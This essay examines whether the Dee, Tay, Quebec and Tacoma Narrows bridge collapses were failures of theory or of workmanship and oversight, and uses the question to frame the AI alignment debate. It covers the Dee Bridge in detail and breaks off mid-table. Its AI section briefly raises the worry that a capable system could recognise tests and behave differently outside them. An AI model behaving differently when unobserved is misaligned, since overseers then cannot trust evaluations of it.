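# Whether classic bridge disasters were failures of theory or of workmanship and oversight, and what that implies for AI alignment

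## Four bridge collapses and the dispute about AI that cites such cases

The Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge in Canada (1907) and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States (1940) all collapsed either before opening or within two years of it. Engineers still teach from these collapses, and people have long explained them in two ways. One explanation is that the engineers lacked scientific knowledge they needed, so no amount of diligence would have kept the bridges up. The other is that people built, checked or managed the bridges badly, and the profession already knew enough to prevent the collapses.

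Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken an interest in this old dispute because they have a similar one about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including in situations where nobody tested it. The bridge collapses can support both the researchers who think alignment needs a theory that nobody has yet worked out and those who think careful engineering is enough.

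### The four bridges

Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester carried trains on cast-iron beams reinforced with wrought-iron ties. On 24 May 1847, eight months after the builders finished it, one span collapsed under a local passenger train. The locomotive reached the far side, but the carriages fell into the river and five people died, according to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*.

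The first Tay Bridge carried the railway across a wide estuary to Dundee on iron lattice girders and slender cast-iron columns. In *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages*, Martin holds Thomas Bouch responsible for its design, construction and maintenance. The central section, known as the "high girders", fell in a storm on the evening of 28 December 1879 with a train inside it. It had thirteen spans, according to the Gazetteer for Scotland's *Tay Bridge Disaster*.

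Everyone on the train died, but *The Investigation of Sudden Deaths and the Tay Bridge Disaster of 1879* (2024) treats the exact number of people aboard as still unknown. ScotlandsPeople's *Tay Bridge Disaster*, a page on a government records site, gives 59 known victims, of whom searchers recovered 46. It also gives an estimate by the inquiry of the time that 74 or 75 people were aboard.

The southern half of the unfinished Quebec Bridge, a steel cantilever bridge over the St. Lawrence River, collapsed on 29 August 1907. Some 19,000 tons of steel fell in about 15 seconds. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) records that Peter Szlapka of the Phoenix Bridge Company had designed the members that failed and that Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had approved them.

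The 1907 Quebec Bridge collapse killed 75 of the 86 workers on shift, according to Radio Canada International's *This day history Canada Aug 29 1907 Quebec Bridge tragedy* (2019). An account from UNC Charlotte lists 86 deaths in one sentence but also reports eleven survivors among the 86 men on the bridge, so the higher figure appears to be a mistake. Thirty-three of the dead were Mohawk ironworkers from the village of Caughnawaga, now Kahnawake.

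Leon Moisseiff's Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940. On 7 November that year, its 2,800-foot main span tore apart in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. No people died, but a dog left in a car did. This is the most familiar of the four collapses, in good part because two local camera-shop owners filmed it.

### How a bridge carries load

A part of a bridge is in tension when the load stretches it and in compression when the load squashes it. Whether the part breaks depends on the stress, which is the force divided by the area of metal that carries it, so a bar with twice the cross-section carries the same force at half the stress. Some materials withstand tension and compression about equally well, but cast iron, which founders make by pouring molten iron into moulds, is weaker in tension. Flakes of carbon run through it and act like tiny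 cracks, which tension opens and compression holds shut. Cast iron also tends to snap without warning, whereas wrought iron or steel would usually stretch first.

Victorian designers already knew this. Stephenson gave the tension edge of his Dee girders more metal than the compression edge, in a ratio of 16 to 3, which UNC Charlotte explains as the ratio of the material's compressive strength to its tensile strength.

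A girder is a beam that rests on a support at each end. When a load bends it, the bottom stretches, which puts it in tension, and the top shortens, which puts it in compression. Cast iron is poorly suited to girders because it is weak in tension. A truss carries the same load with less metal. It is a frame of straight bars joined in triangles, and each bar is mostly stretched or compressed along its length. The long members along the top and bottom are called chords.

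A cantilever bridge reverses this arrangement. Each cantilever arm juts out over the water from a pier, like a balcony from a wall, and an anchor arm on the landward side counterbalances it. In the Quebec design, two cantilever arms of 562.5 feet would hold up a separate 675-foot span between their tips, for a total of 1,800 feet, longer than any earlier cantilever span. Because a cantilever arm droops from its fixed end instead of sagging in the middle like a girder, its top is in tension and its bottom chords are in compression.

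In a suspension bridge, the main cables run over two towers to anchorages on the banks, and the roadway hangs from the cables on vertical hangers. The cables are in tension, which suits steel well, so suspension bridges can span the widest gaps. But a cable changes shape whenever its load shifts, so the roadway needs some stiffness of its own. Nineteenth-century designers usually provided it with deep trusses along the deck.

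Engineers divide the forces on these bridges into dead load (the weight of the structure itself), live load (the traffic), and wind. Dead load may be minor in a small bridge, but it matters more as bridges get larger. If a designer doubles every dimension of a bridge and keeps the same material, its weight increases eight times while the cross-section of each part increases only four times, so the stress from the bridge's own weight doubles. Designers therefore cannot simply scale up a small bridge to make a large one.

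### A factor of safety, and how to use it up

No designer knows loads and strengths exactly, so each leaves a margin. The factor of safety is the load a part can bear divided by the load it is expected to bear:

factor of safety = load at failure ÷ expected load

Suppose a column fails at 600 tons, and its designer expects it to carry 300 tons of dead load and 100 tons of live load. That gives a safety factor of 600 ÷ 400, or 1.5, before three things go slightly wrong.

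| What has changed | Dead load (tons) | Live load (tons) | Load at failure (tons) | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the column as designed | 300 | 100 | 600 | 1.50 |
| The structure turns out 30 per cent heavier | 390 | 100 | 600 | 1.22 |
| The railway also runs heavier trains | 390 | 150 | 600 | 1.11 |
| A flaw also takes a tenth off the column's strength | 390 | 150 | 540 | 1.00 |

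At 1.00 the column is at the point of failure. An investigator looking for a single cause would find three candidates, but none of the three changes would have brought the column down alone.

The numbers are invented but plausible. UNC Charlotte gives the Dee Bridge's safety factor as 1.5 and calls it relatively low. At Quebec, the designers assumed that the anchor arm would weigh about 13.3 million pounds, but it actually weighed about 17.3 million, 30 per cent more.

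A factor of safety protects against loads somewhat larger, and metal somewhat weaker, than the designer expected. It protects much less against kinds of failure that the calculation left out, and two of these matter for these bridges.

Buckling is the sudden sideways bending of a compressed part at a load below the one that would crush it. Pressing down on the end of an upright plastic ruler produces it. The buckling load depends on the part's shape as well as the amount of metal in it. The mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out in the eighteenth century that doubling the length of a slender column cuts its buckling load to a quarter. The compressed edge of a girder can bend sideways in much the same way. Suppose the imaginary column, meant to carry 400 tons, would be crushed at 600 tons but buckles at 380. Its factor of safety, calculated from the crushing load, is still 1.5, but it will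 fail before it carries 400 tons, even if the foundry made it perfectly and the trains are no heavier than planned.

Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part alone. A fifth bridge, the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River, is a clear example. It opened in 1928 and hung from chains of steel bars with an eye at each end. One bar had a small flaw at the eye, which a test with one heavy lorry in 1928 would probably not have revealed. Four decades of traffic enlarged the flaw until the bar broke on 15 December 1967. The chain had no spare bars to take over the load, so the bridge collapsed and 46 people died. UNC Charlotte draws two lessons from the case, one about fatigue and one about structures that fail entirely when a single part fails.

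### The dispute about AI

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They adjust a very large set of numbers until the system responds to many examples as they want, and then they test it. Researchers who call for a theory of alignment object that this procedure produces good behaviour without explaining it, and so gives no way to tell where the good behaviour will end. A more capable system will face situations and have options that no earlier test included, and it may be able to recognise a test and act differently outside it. These researchers want something like structural mechanics, which would let people work out in advance whether a system will go on doing what its developers intend. No such theory exists for present systems, and these researchers think better testing cannot make up for the lack.

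Other researchers think that testing, iteration and careful engineering can be enough to align AI. Builders put up sound bridges for centuries before anyone could calculate stresses, and they learned a great deal from the ones that cracked or sagged. For AI, these researchers propose looking hard for faults in existing systems, correcting them, and moving to stronger systems in steps small enough that lessons from the last one still apply. They also want people other than the developers to check the work. Most would welcome more theory, but they doubt that anyone can produce much of it without working systems to study, and they blame many of AI's present faults on carelessness more than on gaps in the science.

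Bridges seem relevant to this dispute because of one account of how they fail. Sean Brady, a forensic structural engineer, summarises a study of 143 structural accidents that P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker published in 1977. They picked out a series of bridge failures, including the four described above, in which the engineers had followed an accepted design approach with a record of success. The designer, in Sibly and Walker's words, "simply extended the design method once too often". Some influence on strength or stability had been too slight to matter in the early, smaller examples, but it grew as designers moved to larger or lighter structures, until it determined whether the bridge stood.

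Someone worried about AI might cite this account because AI developers also take methods that worked on weaker systems and apply them to more capable ones. Success with the weaker systems does not show where the methods stop working. If Sibly and Walker are right about bridges, that success may even do some harm, because it gives people a reason to stop checking for those limits.

Sibly and Walker's study also gives the other side some support. They found that signs of the new behaviour had appeared before each failure and that the engineers had not acted on them. Several suspension bridges had already moved in the wind before Tacoma Narrows opened, and Sibly and Walker thought that the available information could have alerted Moisseiff. If engineers could have recognised such warnings, the collapses are weak evidence that the knowledge did not exist. Missing the warnings does not prove negligence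 either, since a few odd movements in other people's bridges may mean little to an engineer who has no theory to connect them with his own. The analogy with AI depends on whether each collapse was due to what nobody knew or to what people failed to do.

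## What makes a collapse a failure of theory or a failure of practice

A collapse is a failure of theory if it was caused by behaviour that engineers could not have predicted with the knowledge available at the time, and a failure of practice if properly applying that knowledge would have prevented it. Causes of failures of practice include poor workmanship (materials, castings or assembly that fall short of what the design required), poor oversight (weak checking by people other than the designer or builder), cost cutting and bad individual judgment.

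Some collapses meet neither definition and some meet both, even though the two look like opposites. For example, a flood of a size that comes once in ten thousand years may carry away a bridge whose designer understood floods and whose owner had accepted the risk, which meets neither definition. A collapse meets both if it results from an effect that nobody could predict but that a cautious builder would have found by testing first.

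Much of the difficulty in classifying a collapse is deciding whether the relevant knowledge was "available" to the designer. A result may appear in a physics journal thirty years before any bridge designer hears of it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it was available during that time.

### Six levels between ignorance and neglect

A scale makes these disagreements easier to locate than a pair of labels does:

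1. Nobody anywhere knew of the behaviour that brought the bridge down.
2. Somebody knew, but in another profession or another country.
3. The profession knew, but the designer did not.
4. The designer knew and did not apply the knowledge.
5. The design was right, but the builders departed from it.
6. Warning signs appeared, and nobody acted on them.

Almost everyone would call level 1 a failure of theory and levels 4 and 5 failures of practice. Level 3 usually counts as a failure of practice too, because keeping up with the field is part of a designer's job, although missing a result is more excusable if it was published only a month earlier.

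Level 6 can accompany any of the others. When the King Street Bridge in Melbourne failed in 1962, some of the cracks in its girders had paint in them, according to the Bristol engineer D. I. Blockley in *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety* (1980). The painters had either not noticed the cracks or not reported them. Without theory, an odd movement is harder to recognise as a fault than a crack is, so a lack of theory contributes to some level 6 cases.

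Level 2 is the hardest to classify. Something close to it happened with high-alumina cement, which hardens quickly and therefore suited firms that made precast concrete. British builders used it widely until failures at two London schools in 1973 and 1974, caused partly by the concrete losing strength in warm, damp conditions. Blockley writes that people had already given general warnings about this, but few engineers knew of them. This could be called a failure of theory, because a conscientious designer would not have learned of the danger from his normal reading, or a failure of practice, because the profession only had to circulate what a few people already knew.

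The answer depends partly on why someone is asking. A court judging the designer will want to know what information had reached him, whereas someone deciding whether to fund research or better circulation of existing results will want to know what information existed anywhere. It also matters how much work remained before engineers could use the knowledge. A foreign table of cement strengths only needs translating, but engineers may need ten years of experiments before they can design a bridge with a physicist's equation for an idealised plate. A collapse during those years is much closer to level 1.

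### Three tests and an imaginary footbridge

Three tests help to place a collapse on the scale between failure of theory and failure of practice. The record test is to check what was in print and in use at the time. Textbooks and journals show what engineers could have read, and other bridges of the period show what they did with it. The counterfactual test is to consider whether the bridge would still have collapsed with better theory and the same workmanship and oversight, and whether it would have collapsed with the theory of the day and good workmanship and oversight. The reviewer test is to judge whether an ordinary competent engineer of the period, with the drawings and a normal amount of time, would have caught the fault.

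Imagine a slender steel footbridge that collapses on its opening day while a crowd is walking across it. The deck had begun to sway slightly from side to side. People adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and their steps made it sway more, until a joint gave way.

Suppose nobody had ever described this effect. The record would contain nothing about it, no reviewer would have raised it, and flawless bolts would have made no difference. All three tests would then point to a failure of theory.

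Now suppose a standard textbook had a chapter on the cause of the collapse. The collapse would then be a failure of practice, but investigators would have to check the literature to find that out, because the wreckage would be the same either way. It belongs at level 3 if the designer had not read the chapter and at level 4 if he had read it and skipped the calculation.

In another version, the designer did the calculation and added bracing to stop the sway, but a fitter left out a bolt and the bracing came loose. This is level 5, and also level 6 if an inspector saw the empty hole and didn't report it. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the drawings, so finding this kind of fault requires a site visit.

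The tests can also conflict. If the chapter on swaying had appeared in a medical journal about how people walk, the knowledge would count as in print under the record test, but a bridge engineer reviewing the drawings would very likely have approved them.

Real reviewers also miss things they ought to catch. Part of the Second Narrows Bridge in Vancouver fell during construction in 1958 because a temporary support gave way. Blockley's book describes the calculation sheet for the support's steel beams. An engineer with about three years' experience had worked out the shear stress (the stress from forces that make one part of a beam slide past the next) as if the whole cross-section resisted it, when he should have counted only the web, the thin upright part. The stress came out at half the correct figure, so he concluded that the webs needed no stiffeners. A colleague with 21 years' experience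 checked his work and missed the mistake, although it was an elementary error in well-known theory. The reviewer test therefore has to depend on what a competent person should have found, which is partly a matter of opinion.

The counterfactual test tends to overstate how much a better theory would have helped, because it is easy to assume that the designer would have used it. A firm that skipped the calculations already available to it might well have skipped the new one too.

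### When correcting either fault would have been enough

The footbridge can also fall in a way that has no single cause. Suppose its critical joint has five bolts, each able to carry 2 tons, and the crowd puts 7 tons on the joint. Swaying that nobody knows about adds 2 tons, and a fitter has left out one bolt.

| Condition of the bridge | Joint can carry (tons) | Load on joint (tons) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
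| All bolts in place, no swaying | 10 | 7 | Stands |
| One bolt missing, no swaying | 8 | 7 | Stands |
| All bolts in place, swaying | 10 | 9 | Stands |
| One bolt missing, swaying | 8 | 9 | Falls |

Better theory would have kept this bridge up, because the designer would have prevented the swaying, and so would better workmanship, because the missing bolt would have been in place. The bridge fell only because both faults were present, so there is no fact about which one was "the" cause, and splitting the responsibility equally would be arbitrary. An investigator will probably name the bolt, because leaving out a bolt breaks a rule and failing to foresee an unknown effect does not. That is reasonable in a report, but mechanically the bolt was no more the cause than the swaying was.

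Sometimes each of two faults is also enough to cause a collapse without the other. Suppose a joint can carry only 6 tons because two bolts are missing, and has to carry 11 because swaying adds 4 tons to the load. Replacing the bolts would raise its strength only to 10 tons, and stopping the swaying would lower the load only to 7, so neither repair alone would prevent the collapse. Philosophers call such an event overdetermined. If an investigator applies the counterfactual test by correcting only one fault at a time, both faults will seem harmless. He has to correct them together as well.

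### Doing without the theory

A designer who has never heard of this kind of swaying may still build a bridge that survives it. With eight bolts instead of five, the joint could carry 16 tons, or 12 with two bolts missing, which is enough for the 11 tons in the worst case above. But the extra bolts work only because the swaying in this example adds a fixed load. If the swaying grew for as long as people kept walking, more bolts would only delay the collapse.

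A full-scale test is more useful against an effect like that. The designer could send two hundred volunteers across before opening day, see the deck sway, and brace it without understanding the cause. Thomas Telford did something similar with his suspension bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales. He was working with an unfamiliar type of structure, uncertain materials and hardly any theory. The bridge vibrated when it opened, but he dealt with the problem. Blockley credits Telford's meticulous attention to detail, and advises engineers working at the limits of knowledge to take more care, spend more on preliminary research, and test both models and finished structures.

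A collapse can result from missing theory even when the builders might have prevented it without that theory, by using a larger margin or running a day of trials. This argument needs a limit, because the owner could always have decided not to build, and every collapse would then count as a failure of practice. A fair limit is to count only the precautions that good engineers of the period actually took with unfamiliar designs.

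A full-scale test can reveal an effect that nobody has thought of, but only if the test happens to include the conditions that produce it. In April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had pressurised and depressurised a section of 737 fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design life, without producing any major cracks. The sociologist John Downer explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that engineers tested pressure cycles because they believed the number of cycles was what mattered for fatigue. The test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The aircraft that failed was 19 years old and flew between Hawaiian islands, where salt water had seeped into badly bonded joints in its skin.

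### Hindsight, cause and blame

Downer calls Aloha an "epistemic accident", meaning one caused by engineers relying on an assumption that was reasonable at the time but false. The category is close to a failure of theory but somewhat broader, because an assumption can be reasonable for a whole profession even if somebody outside it has evidence against it.

Such accidents tend to look foreseeable afterwards because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was. Accident investigators are especially prone to it because they already know the fault when they search the files for signs of it, and they often find some. The same files may contain fifty other complaints about problems that never caused a failure, and other bridges may have creaked in the same way for decades without collapsing.

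The British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters in the 1970s and noted that unheeded warnings had preceded them. Downer replies that before an accident, a warning may look no different from the ordinary irregularities of a working machine. He is right that this can happen, but that doesn't mean it happened in a particular case, and he accepts that others may read the Aloha accident differently. The industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that led to cracks in the skin, but it had wrongly assumed that the cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. A less sympathetic reader could put the accident at level 6.

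Investigators can reduce the bias by asking what a document would have meant to someone reading it before the collapse. They can also look for structures that showed the same signs and stayed up. Such cases are hard to find because firms have commercial reasons to keep quiet about near misses, and Blockley found almost no published accounts of them. *Learning from failure*, a page by the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), describes Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, a British scheme that now publishes safety reports anonymously.

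Hindsight especially distorts judgments of blame, which are separate from judgments of cause. The cause explains how the bridge came down, while blaming someone means holding that he should have acted differently, given what he knew or ought to have known. If a footbridge falls because its design allows a kind of swaying that nobody has ever heard of, the designer's drawings caused the collapse, but he is blameless. A fitter who leaves out a bolt is careless even if the bridge stands for a century.

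Blockley thinks it would perhaps be unfair to blame the designers who specified high-alumina cement, because so many others would have done the same. After the Aloha accident, the official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, but Downer argues that the more important cause was the fuselage design, which should have kept any tear small but did not. He acknowledges that people who were at fault could abuse his argument by claiming that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

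### How Blockley classified 23 accidents

Engineers have tried to sort real failures along these lines. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, assessed 23 major accidents and ranked them by how inevitable they looked. He concluded that human error of one form or another was the dominant reason for them. The list includes the Tay, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges but not the Dee. His categories, which his 1980 book sets out in full, match the six levels only in part:

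| Blockley's category | Place on the six-level scale |
|---|---|
| (a) Unusually high load or low strength, by chance | Outside it |
| (b) Behaviour poorly understood, as the designer is aware | Close to level 1, but with a known gap |
| (c) Fire, flood, earthquake or other independent hazard | Outside it |
| (d) Behaviour that existing technology does not adequately explain | Levels 1 and 2 |
| (e) Well-understood behaviour that the designer fails to allow for | Levels 3 and 4 |
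| (f) Error during construction | Level 5 |
| (g) Financial, political or industrial pressure on the project | May lie behind levels 3 to 6 |
| (h) Misuse or improper alteration of the structure | Mostly outside it |

Blockley turned the categories into statements that would be true of a sound project, such as that the designers had missed no well-known behaviour. For each accident, he rated from 0.2 to 1 how much he doubted each statement and how much it mattered to the collapse, then multiplied the two ratings. A very doubtful and very important statement scored 1, and a fairly safe but important one scored 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. The maximum total for each statement over all 23 accidents was therefore 23.

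| What the statement concerned | Total score |
|---|---|
| Design error, including well-known behaviour that the designer missed | 15.48 |
| Construction error | 11.88 |
| Contractor's site control | 11.76 |
| Designer's site staff | 11.68 |
| Research and development information | 10.88 |
| Unknown effects in materials | 9.32 |
| New structural behaviour | 6.52 |
| Random hazards | 1.24 |

Failures of practice scored higher than failures of theory, but a shortage of research scored nearly as high as construction error. Blockley warned that the totals were only relative indications. He made the judgments himself, with hindsight, and had chosen accidents serious enough to have had individual inquiries. He also reports an objection from Walker, Sibly's co-author, that the designers would have scored their projects quite differently while working on them.

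Other researchers have attributed an even larger share of failures to human error. Love et al. (2011) cite a 1976 study by Matousek and Schneider for the claim that gross errors can cause 80 to 90 per cent of structural failures. How much we can infer about theory from such figures depends on what the researchers count as an error. Blockley's "human error" includes the gradual overextension of a successful design that Sibly and Walker described, which many people would call a failure of theory.

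Blockley's scores are least informative about level 2, because his category (d) covers both behaviour that nobody understood and behaviour that specialists or other disciplines understood but the profession had not absorbed. One of his 25 statements did cover whether other disciplines had information that the designer could have used, but it was the only one he left out of the scoring.

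## The Dee Bridge, 1847, where the verdict depends on a disputed cause

The Dee collapse has four main explanations, and they lead to different verdicts. If the girder buckled sideways, it failed in a way that no engineer could have calculated for another fifty years. If it cracked because the load was too great for a brittle metal, following the ordinary rules of 1846 would probably have prevented the collapse.

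### Girders of cast and wrought iron

Drawing on earlier studies, *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013) recounts that Stephenson first planned five arched spans on heavy masonry piers, but the riverbed could not bear the weight. He switched to three long iron spans. In each span, each of the two tracks ran between a pair of girders, so the bridge had twelve girders. A casting could not be much longer than 35 feet, so each girder consisted of three castings bolted end to end. Accounts put the clear span at 95 or 98 feet.

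Wrought-iron bars along the sides helped hold the castings together, and Stephenson expected them to take some of the tension. Engineers called this a trussed girder. Charles Vignoles made the first recorded use of one in 1831, according to *Army Architects* (Weiler, 1987), a history of the Royal Engineers, the army corps that supplied Britain's railway inspectors. By 1847 more than a hundred such bridges were in use or under construction. The Dee spans were nearly ten feet longer than any other.

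The factor of safety of 1.5 applied to the castings alone, and Stephenson's formula for the castings came from tests on much shorter girders with the load at the centre. Velez writes that Stephenson relied on the bars to raise the factor to an acceptable level, but he had no precise way to calculate how much they added, so the real margin depended on a guess.

### How the ties could add compression

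When a girder is loaded, its bottom edge stretches and its top edge shortens. The level between them where the length stays the same is called the neutral axis. Bending also stretches the bars, which then pull their two ends towards each other. Because those ends are fixed to the girder, the pull squeezes the casting along its length.

The effect depends on the height at which the squeeze acts. Below the neutral axis, it compresses the bottom edge and offsets some of the tension there, which cast iron resists poorly, but above the axis it compresses the top edge and stretches the bottom edge further. Stephenson's bars ran low along the middle of the girder but sloped up at each end to brackets on top of it, so they pulled on the casting well above the neutral axis. Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* calls this "a fatal mistake".

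This reasoning applies most clearly near the ends of the girder. In the middle, a tight bar should have held the girder up a little, like the cable of a suspension bridge, as designers seem to have intended. But most of the casting's metal was in its bottom edge, which lowered the neutral axis towards the bars and gave them little leverage. Even in the middle, the bars would probably have added compression to the slender top edge while relieving the bottom only slightly.

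All of this assumes the bars were tight. Captain John Simmons, the inspector who examined the bridge after the accident, found them loose. Loose bars could neither have strengthened the girder nor have squeezed it much.

### What the inspector knew

General Charles Pasley inspected the bridge for the government on 20 October 1846 and reported it safe. Around the same time, three linked trains weighing about 90 tons crossed it as a public show of its strength. Pasley later explained that he had compared the bridge with a similar one over the Ouse at York, which had stood, and that the Dee girders were deeper in proportion. Weiler finds that in his other inspections, too, Pasley expected a design that had worked before to work again when scaled to the new span. That method cannot detect a weakness that grows with the span.

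Nobody had told Pasley that one of the Dee castings had already cracked through its bottom edge. Stephenson had blamed a casting defect and replaced the piece. Painters working on the bridge also saw it sag under trains, and one measured 5½ inches of sag with his ruler, according to Petroski (2007) in *Why Things Break*. Their observations apparently never reached Stephenson. These unheeded warnings belong at level 6.

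There was also a warning about trussed girders in general. In April 1847, a month before the collapse, members of the Institution of Civil Engineers discussed a trussed cast-iron beam that had failed in a Manchester mill. William Fairbairn, who had long experience of building in iron, argued that the rods had weakened the casting. Stephenson, Vignoles and others defended the type and said that this beam's rods were badly placed and its designer had miscalculated its strength. Pasley blamed the mortar in the walls. The discussion came too late to change the design of the Dee Bridge, but Stephenson had agreed that badly placed rods could contribute to a failure, and he could still have checked the rods on his bridge.

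### Stephenson's defence

Stephenson told the inquest that the train had left the rails and struck the girder from the side. Three leading engineers, Vignoles, Joseph Locke and Thomas Gooch, agreed. Locke said the fragments proved it, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Railway accidents* in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

The driver's account, in an 1847 newspaper report reproduced by the University of Liverpool, counts against Stephenson and Locke. He felt the rails sinking beneath him on the third span and put on steam. The carriages broke away only after that, and the jerk threw the tender (the fuel wagon behind the engine) off the rails. Henry Robertson, an engineer who gave evidence on the last day, said that the physical signs Stephenson and Locke cited, such as paint on the tender and a broken carriage wheel, could all be disproved.

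If Stephenson was right, the collapse was mostly a failure of neither theory nor practice, because it began with an accident to the train. But he would still bear some blame, because he could have foreseen that a train might leave the rails, and he had put brittle girders right beside them. Early in 1848 the *Chester Chronicle* reported that someone driving in a bolt had seriously fractured another of the Dee girders with a hammer blow.

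The jury rejected the explanation that a sideways blow had broken the girder. They found that the deaths were accidental and that the girder had been too weak for fast trains. The coroner had discouraged them from finding negligence, but they added that the eleven remaining girders were just as dangerous and that no girder bridge of "so brittle and treacherous a metal" was safe for passenger trains. They asked the government to investigate all such bridges.

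### Damage from repeated loading

The jury's finding agreed with a report by Simmons and James Walker. Simmons was only 26, and the government seems to have added Walker, a former president of the Institution of Civil Engineers, to give the report more authority. They measured how far the surviving girders bent under standing and moving loads, and concluded that the bars were almost useless and that the castings were not strong enough without them. In their view, repeated loads close to the breaking weight had gradually weakened the girder, and the new ballast and the speed of the train had then broken it.

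The ballast was a five-inch layer of stone that Stephenson had ordered that day to protect the timber deck from hot cinders. Most estimates put it at about 18 tons, though Robertson said 25. The train that fell was the first to cross after workmen laid it, which can hardly be a coincidence. But the total load was no greater than loads the bridge had already borne, according to Mirli Books' *Brunel's GWR Skew Bridge at Hanwell III Disaster*. If so, overloading alone cannot explain the collapse. Either the girder had weakened, as Simmons and Walker thought, or a fast train strained it in a way earlier loads had not.

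Engineers in 1847 had no good theory of fatigue. Many believed that repeated shocks turned fibrous iron into weaker crystals. But they had a rule, which Robertson described to the inquest, that a girder should carry no more than a third or a quarter of its breaking weight, and a smaller fraction if it was large. The Dee castings had a factor of safety of 1.5, which means they were loaded to two-thirds of their breaking weight. Following the rule would have at least halved the stress in them, and they would probably have survived.

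The collapse was therefore a failure of practice by the counterfactual test, at level 4 if Stephenson knew the rule as well as Robertson did. The reviewer test is less conclusive. Locke, Vignoles and Gooch thought the girder strong enough even after it had fallen, so an ordinary engineer checking the drawings might have passed it. But Vignoles and Gooch had used trussed girders themselves, so they were hardly neutral.

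### Sideways buckling

The engineer and historian Henry Petroski argued in 1994 that the girder had buckled, and UNC Charlotte accepts this as the most likely cause. The girder had flanges, or projecting strips, along its top and bottom edges. The top flange was a long, thin strip in compression, with only three-sixteenths as much metal as the bottom one, and the ties could compress it further. The deck timbers also rested on the inner side of the bottom flange, so every train twisted the girder as well as bending it.

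If the top flange bows slightly to one side, the girder leans, the load twists it further, and the flange bows more. Engineers call this lateral-torsional buckling. It hardly affects short girders, so earlier bridges could stand for years without anyone noticing it. *Success Syndrome* (Petroski, 1994) describes the Dee as a case where scaling up a successful design made a latent weakness dominant. As a rough guide, Euler's formula for columns predicts that lengthening a thin strut from 88 feet to 98 cuts its buckling load by about a fifth.

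A theory of this kind of buckling in beams did not appear until 1899, when Ludwig Prandtl in Germany and A. G. M. Michell in Australia independently published solutions. Both solutions covered thin rectangular beams, and extending them to flanged girders took further work. If buckling was the cause, the record test points to a failure of theory. The Bridge Failure Database's *Iron Bridge in Cheshire (Dee River)* gives the same verdict, listing the cause as "Limited knowledge".

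Even so, a cautious builder might have found the weakness by experiment. The foundry tested the girders with the load spread evenly across both sides of the bottom flange, but the bridge's deck timbers loaded only one side. Stephenson knew how to investigate an unfamiliar structure. In April 1845 he had proposed crossing the Menai Strait with huge wrought-iron tubes, and he had Fairbairn and the experimenter Eaton Hodgkinson help him develop the design, with tests on a model tube. That proposal came two years before the Dee collapse, although the Open University's *Early disasters* presents his move to wrought iron and stricter testing as a response to it.

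Stephenson probably took less trouble over the Dee bridge because it looked like a slightly longer version of a familiar one. Good engineers of the period tested unfamiliar designs, so it is fair to fault him for not testing this one under realistic loads. On that view, if the bridge failed by buckling, the collapse was a failure of practice as well as of theory.

### A crack at a decorative corner

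The materials engineers Peter Lewis and C. R. Gagg published the most recent explanation in 2004. The girder's castings had a cavetto, a concave moulding borrowed from carpentry, where the upright web met the flange. Lewis and Gagg thought its sharp corners had concentrated the stress. A small flaw at one corner could then have grown into a crack as trains passed, until the weight of the ballast and the last train broke the girder.

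To test the idea, they made a polymer scale model of the girder's cross-section and bent one side of the bottom flange, as the deck timbers would have done. Under polarised light, which makes stress in a transparent material visible, the stress was greatest at the corners of the moulding. A crack was likely to start there, but the test cannot establish that one did. Because parts of the girder were lost in the river and no fracture surfaces survive, the Open University's course on the Tay Bridge disaster calls the fatigue explanation "entirely academic".

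The remaining evidence is hard to interpret. The two cracks in the fallen girder started at its lower face, where the iron was in tension. A milkman watching from about 700 yards away also said he saw a crack open from the bottom. The National Transport Trust's *Dee Bridge Chester* objects that buckling does not explain brittle cracking. But cast iron usually snaps however it is overloaded, so a girder that began to buckle would crack too. Robertson noticed that the metal bulged at the top of the break and concluded that the top flange had been crushed first. But a beam that cracks from below can also crush its top edge as it folds.

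The casting that Stephenson replaced is more helpful, because it cracked through its bottom flange months before anyone laid the ballast. This shows that a Dee girder could crack in tension under ordinary conditions, though Stephenson may have been right that that casting was defective. The evidence therefore slightly favours cracking over buckling.

Engineers already knew something about sharp corners. In 1843 the Scottish engineer W. J. M. Rankine told the Institution of Civil Engineers that railway axles should change diameter gradually instead of in abrupt steps. But a girder designer might easily not have seen that this advice applied to him. That places the moulding at about level 2. The thin margin is harder to excuse. Engineers knew that the quality of cast iron varied greatly between foundries, and they tested sample bars for that reason. A girder loaded to a quarter of its breaking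 weight could probably have tolerated both the corner and a small flaw. If the girder cracked at the corner, the collapse was mainly a failure of practice.

### The Royal Commission of 1847 to 1849

The railways made some repairs without settling the cause. Thorpe's *An early railway disaster in the parliamentary papers* explains that they propped up the York bridge. At the Dee they put a timber framework under the girders, which divided each span into three lengths of about 30 feet. When Simmons tested the bridge again in 1848, it sagged by no more than three-sixteenths of an inch. Shorter spans reduce bending, buckling and fatigue, so the repair made sense whichever of these had broken the girder.

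The government also appointed a Royal Commission on the use of iron in railway structures at the request of the Railway Commissioners, who thought engineers did not know enough about how iron behaved under heavier and faster trains. The experiments were too expensive for individuals, and the Railway Commissioners did not want to wait for more accidents to supply the data. They evidently saw a gap in knowledge as well as a badly designed bridge.

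Two Royal Engineers, Henry James and Douglas Galton, carried out the main experiments at Portsmouth dockyard:

| Experiment | Result | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking cast-iron bars of different sizes under a steady load | Larger castings fell further short of their calculated strength because they had soft centres | Make test bars as thick as the planned casting |
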